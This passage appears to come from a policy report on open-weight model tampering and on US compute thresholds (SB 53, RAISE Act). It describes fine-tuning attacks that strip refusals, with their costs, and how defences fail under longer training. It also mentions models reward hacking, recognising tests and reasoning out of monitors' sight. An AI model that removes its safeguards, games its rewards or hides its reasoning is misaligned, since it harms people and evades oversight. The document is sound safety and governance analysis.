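Another weakness is that OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out during the testing, and gpt-oss looked like a smaller advance once they were included than it had when compared with DeepSeek R1-0528 alone. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to High capability without any single release seeming important.

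### Removing refusals and adding ability

The two halves of OpenAI's test require very different things of an attacker. Removing refusals takes little effort because the knowledge is already in the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could make a model comply with harmful requests, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

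Later work finds the same weakness in newer and larger models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special protection against tampering. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

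In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so extra size seems to give no protection. The larger model is the same size as the one in the small job, and each training run used far fewer examples than that job's 10,000. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards of many models, so some people will remove them by accident.

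Adding ability is harder, and how much fine-tuning can add depends on the base model, the data and the compute. OpenAI had excellent training tools and specialist data, but cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss, which was limited by its general competence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that pre-training gives a model its abilities and that later training mostly brings them out. The OpenAI result fits this view, but gpt-oss had already received extensive reasoning training, and the same effort might add more to a model without it.

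Data matters because a model cannot easily show knowledge it never acquired. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pre-training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The model then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. To add the missing knowledge, someone would have to find suitable data and train on it, which is more work than removing refusals.

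### Attempts to make models resist

Developers want to release models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people who invent defences against fine-tuning often claim that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. They also report that the best defences fail after several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

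Training for longer is often enough to defeat these defences. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four open-weight models and kept the same attack going for longer. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. An attacker can decide how long to train after the defender has chosen a defence and released the model.

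In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept harmful compliance close to its original level, but they assumed the attacker would leave a protected part of the model in place. Someone with ordinary open weights does not have to do that.

A more promising approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats, for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand, and filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. But by the usual rule, fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100, which costs about $16.

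In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At regular intervals during pre-training, they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring the model to the level of one trained on unfiltered data.

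| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grows with model size. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model's error on general text was almost unchanged, but the model got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve.

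The protection is still small in absolute terms. The largest model was pre-trained on about 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could undo the suppression with about 0.01% as many, which would take one H100 about half a minute. Nobody has tested whether the same share holds for the 70-billion-parameter model, but if it did, the attacker would need about 1.5 billion tokens, 440 chip-hours and less than $800. Suppression would then make the attack about 150 times as expensive as the small job, but the attack would still leave only about two fingerprints under Shavit's design.

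The method also does not affect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use harmful information placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Filtering and suppression are worth having because they make an attacker find data and spend more, but they do not make the attack large enough for a monitor of large runs to notice.

### Release as the last point of control

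Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot add safeguards or withdraw access, as OpenAI's model card acknowledges. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

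*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, but that controls a hosting company applies from outside, such as checks on customers, can persist. These outside controls don't reach someone who runs the model on their own machine.

Monitoring could also, in principle, detect large modifications of a public model. If the attacker in OpenAI's test spent $1 million on monitored chips, the job would leave about 2,300 fingerprints. A rule on large training runs could therefore still catch a serious attempt to add capabilities, but it would miss the removal of refusals and probably also narrow additions that need little compute.

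For those changes, a regulator can enforce rules only before release, which is why the argument for large-run rules relies on control over base models. A regulator could make passing a test like OpenAI's a condition of release. The METR review suggests that the regulator should also set the pass mark in advance and publish it. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that problems can emerge while the developer can still withdraw the model.

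Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. A compute threshold would not necessarily have required OpenAI to run its test. Training OpenAI's model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of a 10^25 limit. A rule on release may therefore need a lower threshold than a rule on training, or one based on what the model can do. It would also need to apply across borders, since the three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison all came from Chinese companies.

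### What the lag of open models buys

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that found a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The gap for a particular dangerous ability may be wider or narrower than the gap in benchmark scores.

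The lag between closed and open-weight models gives governments some of the time that Pilz and colleagues want them to spend building defences. During this lag, a new dangerous ability is mostly confined to closed models, whose developers can filter requests, ban users and correct mistakes. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, open-weight models would have reached the same level between January and July 2026.

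That is enough time to fix known software flaws or tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but probably too little to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The model's release leaves almost no further time to prepare, because removing its refusals takes a few hours at most.

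## Reasoning training: large gains from later training

Reasoning training can improve a model that has not had it far more than OpenAI's extra training improved gpt-oss. The size of that gain tests the fourth premise behind rules on large training runs, that a little compute adds little general ability.

### Gains measured in training compute

Researchers had reason to doubt the premise before reasoning models appeared. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose the best of many answers. Such techniques are hard to compare, because five extra points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller advance than five points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement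 into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same result. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance, p.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
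4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, so the gain on those tests is at least 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of Toolformer's original training compute. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute, so the gain varies by test.

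| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
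| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Learning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1% is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If fine-tuning with that much compute matched the gain from a fivefold increase, the model would do as well on the relevant test as one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while its own total would rise only from 6.3 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

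The InstructGPT row is a reason not to read too much into these gains. A gain of several thousand at one thing and nothing at many others isn't general ability, whereas more pre-training tends to improve a model at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's published results, without running experiments of their own, and have little confidence in any single figure. Their survey is good evidence that training that uses little compute can improve particular skills, which supporters of large-run rules already concede. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability thought to be dangerous.

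### What reasoning training added

Reasoning training is harder to reconcile with the premise because its gains are broader. Epoch AI discussed two examples in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The reasoning model o1, at its "high" setting, scored 77% and 95%. OpenAI has not said which model it built o1 on or how much extra training it took. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI also judges that using the same compute for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

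The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a known base model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, slightly more than the large job's 16%.

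Part of o1-high's improvement over GPT-4o comes from using more computation to answer each question, though training makes that extra computation productive. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and o1-high is the version that does this most.

Mathematics and science questions with definite answers also resemble the problems used in reasoning training. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o between 128 and 130, depending on the version, and o1 at 142, which is a large general improvement. DeepSeek's gain looks smaller on this scale. R1, the finished reasoning model that followed R1-Zero, scores 139, only 3 points more than the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the model family that supplied its base. The comparison is a little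 unfair to R1, because that version of V3 came out two months after R1 and had improved post-training of its own. Even so, a jump from 10% to 71% on one competition overstates how much the model improved overall.

### Reasoning training against ten times more pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it unlikely that later enhancements would make a model more capable than rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training. OpenAI's models partly test this view. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times the pre-training of its predecessors. OpenAI released it without reasoning training.

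Pachocki published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models along with the perplexity proposal of November 2026. OpenAI measured this loss, where lower is better, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic then compared those figures with scores from its internal version of Epoch AI's index. The losses and internal scores in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange. The table also includes Epoch AI's public scores.

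| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which fits Epoch AI's guess that they share a base. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base than either, but o1 and o3 beat it. Reasoning training therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in pre-training, and used a fraction of the compute if Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right. This doesn't refute Heim and Koessler, because they wrote of "orders of magnitude" and GPT-4.5 had only one order of magnitude more pre-training. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have been better still.

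Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The early figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so reasoning training has not replaced it as a source of progress.

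### Compute that nobody adds to the total

Distillation makes a model's training compute an even worse guide to its ability. Making a distilled model takes compute to train the teacher, to generate the teacher's outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. Regulators usually count only the student's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

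Suppose the small job is a distillation, and its 10 million tokens come from a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP, about twice the 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP used to train the student on it. The teacher's own training took 24 million times as much compute as the student's. A regulator who counts only the student's training misses nearly all the compute behind the result. But if the regulator added the teacher's training, a job of three chip-hours would exceed any threshold now in use, and so would every other small model that learned from the same teacher.

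Distillation depends on someone having done a large training run, so it partly supports the premise that governments can apply control to base models. But the student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, and a company can keep its weights private while selling answers to millions of customers. To prevent distillation, the company would have to detect which customers were collecting answers for training.

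Other computation also goes uncounted. Generating artificial training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. Reinforcement learning often relies on a separate reward model trained to score attempts, and the compute for this model rarely appears in the total. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out most of these additional uses.

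### How large later training has become

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute and both trends continued, the two would be equal in four to seven months. Developers could not have sustained that pace without running out of chips, but Epoch AI expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the compute used to train leading models.

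Public figures for 2026 do not show whether that has happened. The 17% of chip-hours reported in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* comes from one model family. Anthropic's disclosed figures for its Claude models are upper limits on total compute and do not separate pre-training from reinforcement learning.

This growth supports a reading of the evidence that is more favourable to large-run rules. When reasoning training was only a few per cent of a run, a monitor could easily overlook it. At 17% or more, it is itself a large run, using thousands of chips for weeks, and Shavit's design would log it like any other large run.

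Reasoning training also needs a strong model to start from. Epoch AI stresses this, and the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest the same. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2023 that several enhancements worked only on sufficiently large models. Epoch AI still expects new abilities to appear first among the developers who spend the most on compute, which would keep compute useful as a first filter.

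### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which complicates that reading. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability so quickly that, in Kaplan's view, a model's total compute is now a much weaker indicator of its ability than its pre-training loss. 机器之心 also reports a prediction that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

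A developer's research can be expensive even when its final training run is cheap. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million at 40% utilisation and $1.80 per chip-hour, so that quarter's spending would have paid for about 80 such runs.

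Anthropic's models may escape a legal duty tied to 10^26 FLOP, but an inspector would easily find the company because it is one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. A regulator could address this by tying the duty to the company's spending or by lowering the threshold, though opponents dispute whether 10^25 would be too low.

The disclosure matters more for what others could do later with the same methods. backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. As the compute needed for a frontier model falls, more clusters become big enough to train one. Replying to backslashN, the user Vladimir Nesov guessed that the most capable Claude models took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If so,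 repeating that result would now take about 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a secret project at the current frontier would still need a very large cluster.

### A limit on perplexity

If compute is becoming a poor measure, a limit could apply to something closer to ability. This is the idea behind the limits that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. Its logarithm is the pre-training loss:

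log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text the model has not seen, and P(t) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. The perplexity is low because OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and code is fairly predictable.

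Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. In the proposal, as Davidmanheim quotes it, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would be choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens. The best unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026.

Such a limit could take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the next models would enter Pachocki's range in under three months. Growth in capabilities index scores did not speed up nearly as much, so an equal fall in perplexity does not always bring an equal gain in ability.

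Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from later training, because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this objection in reply to Pachocki, and the OpenAI figures support it. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Neither the small job nor the large job would affect compliance, since both start from a base model that has already passed.

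Kaplan also thinks that a company prevented by a perplexity limit from improving its base models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models, and could even slip some ordinary next-token training into that stage. Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what its developers wanted.

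Anthropic offered some evidence for this from four models that went through post-training together. In automated tests for undesirable behaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. The larger base models seemed to learn good behaviour more reliably. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the best result is especially doubtful because that model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can check it. The evidence so far is too thin to say which danger is greater, but either way, a rule that restricts only pre-training makes post-training more attractive.

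A developer could also make its model's perplexity worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Customers don't buy a model for its perplexity, so a worse figure wouldn't hurt sales.

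Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit as a first step. They worry more that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. That system could then find ways around the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that progress would jump if somebody broke the limit or stole the methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that companies could use the waiting time to improve their methods. Anthropic's alternative is to measure finished models as well, including how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research, with independent evaluators working inside the companies.

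### Below a legal number, or small enough to hide

A training run can be below a legal threshold and still be far too big to conceal. The table applies the earlier assumptions to four amounts of training. The first three are shares of the 70-billion-parameter model's original run, and the last is a complete run at Anthropic's upper figure. Utilisation is 20% for reasoning training and 40% for the rest.

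| Training | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s | Fingerprints under Shavit's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement costing 1% of the original run | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2 days | 180 |
| Reasoning training at 10% | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5 weeks | 3,600 |
| Reasoning training at 20% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10 weeks | 7,300 |
| Complete run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 8 years | 290,000 |

None of these would exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only the first three could realistically run on 1,000 unregistered chips. On registered chips, all four would leave fingerprints, even the 1% enhancement. Shavit's inspectors could then ask for records, although the training-data proofs of Choi and colleagues would not help them check records of reinforcement learning.

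Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on what "a little compute" means. Ten per cent of a large run is small relative to the whole, and it can greatly improve a model's general ability. But it is still hundreds of thousands of chip-hours. There is no comparable evidence that a job of three chip-hours can do the same, except by copying some of a stronger teacher model's abilities.

As training comes to need less compute, more training runs will become small enough to hide. If the training efficiency of language models improves at the pace measured in image recognition, a two-month run on 1,000 H100s will match today's 10^26-FLOP models in a little over four years. If efficiency triples every year, it would take about three and a half years. A hidden project would need the improved methods as well as the chips.

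A hidden project could avoid the wait by starting from an open-weight model and adding only reasoning training. But the best open-weight models already have most of the easy gains from this training. At the end of 2025, the best ones on Epoch AI's index were already reasoning models. They scored about 145, compared with 154 for the best closed model. Ten more weeks of reinforcement learning on 1,000 chips would probably improve such a model much less than the same training improved R1-Zero.

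## How United States rules have counted fine-tuning

Reasoning training can make a model much more capable while leaving its total compute far below a legal threshold, so it matters whether a law counts that training. Since 2023, American lawmakers have mostly used the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, but have treated training after the initial run in several ways.

### From the 2023 order to the state laws

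President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order had no rule on fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain how a developer could have used that omission. A company that wanted to improve on a model below the threshold would have to report if it trained a new one from scratch with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it might not have to if it fine-tuned the old model on general-purpose data, even if the two stages together exceeded the threshold. For example, it could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and later fine-tune it with another 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26.

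The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, so the department could have settled the question. It had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The gap probably had little practical effect, because Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024.

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in August 2024, set separate thresholds for training and fine-tuning. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with less compute was a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy.

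Fine-tuning therefore counted only if the starting model was already covered. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a developer could have trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.4 × 10^26. The cost test would also have excluded larger runs as computing prices fell. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million at $1.80 per H100-hour, but if the price fell below $1.44, the run would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law.

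An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have dealt with both problems. It also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have included a model that reached that level through reasoning training, whatever its total compute. But developers would have had to guess benchmark scores before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, and in his veto message he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks.

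A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is now in force. The law's text, published in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law has no cost test, and it counts these additions whether or not the earlier model was above the threshold. A company that trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 10^25 therefore has a frontier model.

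New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition as California's law, repeats its counting rule almost word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

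### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It went further than California's law by also covering models made from these by knowledge distillation. The distilled models had to have capabilities similar to the original model's, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

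Suppose a teacher model above the threshold generated the small job's 10 million tokens. Under the original act, that $5 job could have produced a frontier model if the student ended up with similar capabilities. The person who ran it would still have had no duties because, as Cooley explains, the act covered only developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million altogether. The distillation clause would mainly have stopped large companies from treating their distilled models as unregulated. Under the amended act, the student's total includes only its own training.

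Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company might exploit this by training a teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a distilled student model that is below the threshold. They cite cases in which distilled models needed about a tenth of the teacher's compute, and suggest that regulators account for savings of up to tenfold when applying a threshold to such models. A student trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as 1.2 × 10^26.

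California's SB 53 would still cover the company even if it kept the teacher hidden, because the law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, whether or not they have released it. If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, it must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the transparency report that a frontier model requires.

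### Whose compute counts

SB 53 puts duties on a "frontier developer", and the definition of that term limits the counting rule. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. This most naturally means that the person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves.

This protects people who fine-tune other companies' models. Someone who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and runs the small job on it has a frontier model, but has used only 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP and so has no duties. The same wording leaves a gap when two companies share the work. If one trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 10^25, the result passes the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might decide otherwise, because the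 definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes "the original training run". New York's amended act uses the same ambiguous wording.

A developer that deploys a "substantially modified version" of its own frontier model must publish a new transparency report before or at the same time. This test doesn't depend on compute, so in principle it could cover a fine-tuning job of three chip-hours that removed a model's refusals. But large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial, so they largely set the test themselves.

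For an open-weight model, the more useful duty applies before release, when a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. This includes the foreseeable risk that deploying the model would contribute to a mass-casualty attack. A careful assessment would consider what others could do by fine-tuning the weights. The law doesn't require a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and that model was far too small to be covered anyway.

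### A rule based on 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos considered adding all later training to the total, as California later did, but decided against it because fine-tuning is too common for regulators to follow. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting later training only if it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. Several smaller rounds would be added together.

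They derive the figure from the Chinchilla study, in which DeepMind researchers measured how a language model's loss falls as its training compute grows. If compute rises from C to C′ and loss falls from L to L′, the relation they use is

L′ / L = (C′ / C)^(−0.15)

Loss in the study's data varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for a drop of 2%, or two standard deviations, to be 95% sure that a model has really improved. Setting L′ / L to 0.98 gives

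C′ / C = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An extra 14.4% of compute is thus the smallest addition whose effect they could detect, and they round it up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more compute can remove. In the Chinchilla study's formula, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of about 1.94, and 1.69 of that would remain however much compute the developer used. To cut the total loss by 2%, a developer would have to cut the removable part by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the original compute. The 15% figure makes more sense as a practical line between typical fine-tuning, at about 1%, and something closer to a new training run.

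Their worked example is also wrong. They write that, under their rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would meet the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to the compute used for such a model gives only 1.7 × 10^25. To reach the threshold with 15% more compute, a model must already have been trained with at least 8.7 × 10^25. They may have confused the compute used to train the base model with 15% of the threshold, which is also 1.5 × 10^25.

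The mistake affects their claim that regulators could cope, which rests on their count of fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The right figure would have given an even lower count, so the mistake makes this part of their case look weaker than it is. They also estimate that fine-tuning with 15% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $15 million, which few individuals or research groups could afford.

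A more serious problem is that the rule measures later training by its expected effect on pre-training loss. Reasoning training makes a model better at solving problems but may barely change that loss. If Epoch AI's guess is right, o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so the 15% rule would not have counted it, even though it greatly improved general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos plot the test scores of three families of models that were fine-tuned with less than 10% of the compute used for their original training, and acknowledge that such fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. They also quote a report that one technique can "drastically improve performance" on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute.

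Whether fine-tuning exceeds a limit can even depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. In the model family where reinforcement learning took 17% of all chip-hours, it used about 20% as many chip-hours as everything else. If its utilisation was half as high, as in the earlier comparison of the small and large jobs, it used only about 10% as many FLOP. It would then exceed a 15% limit measured in chip-hours but not one measured in FLOP.

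### The two jobs under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to both modifications of the 70-billion-parameter model, and to the company that adds 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming one developer does all the training in each case.

| Rule | Small job | Large job | 10^25 FLOP added to a 9.5 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear, but total far below 10^26 | Unclear, but total far below 10^26 | Unclear, and the answer decides whether the developer must report |
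| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Counted, total 6.3 × 10^24 | Counted, total 7.3 × 10^24 | Counted, total 1.05 × 10^26, so the model is covered |
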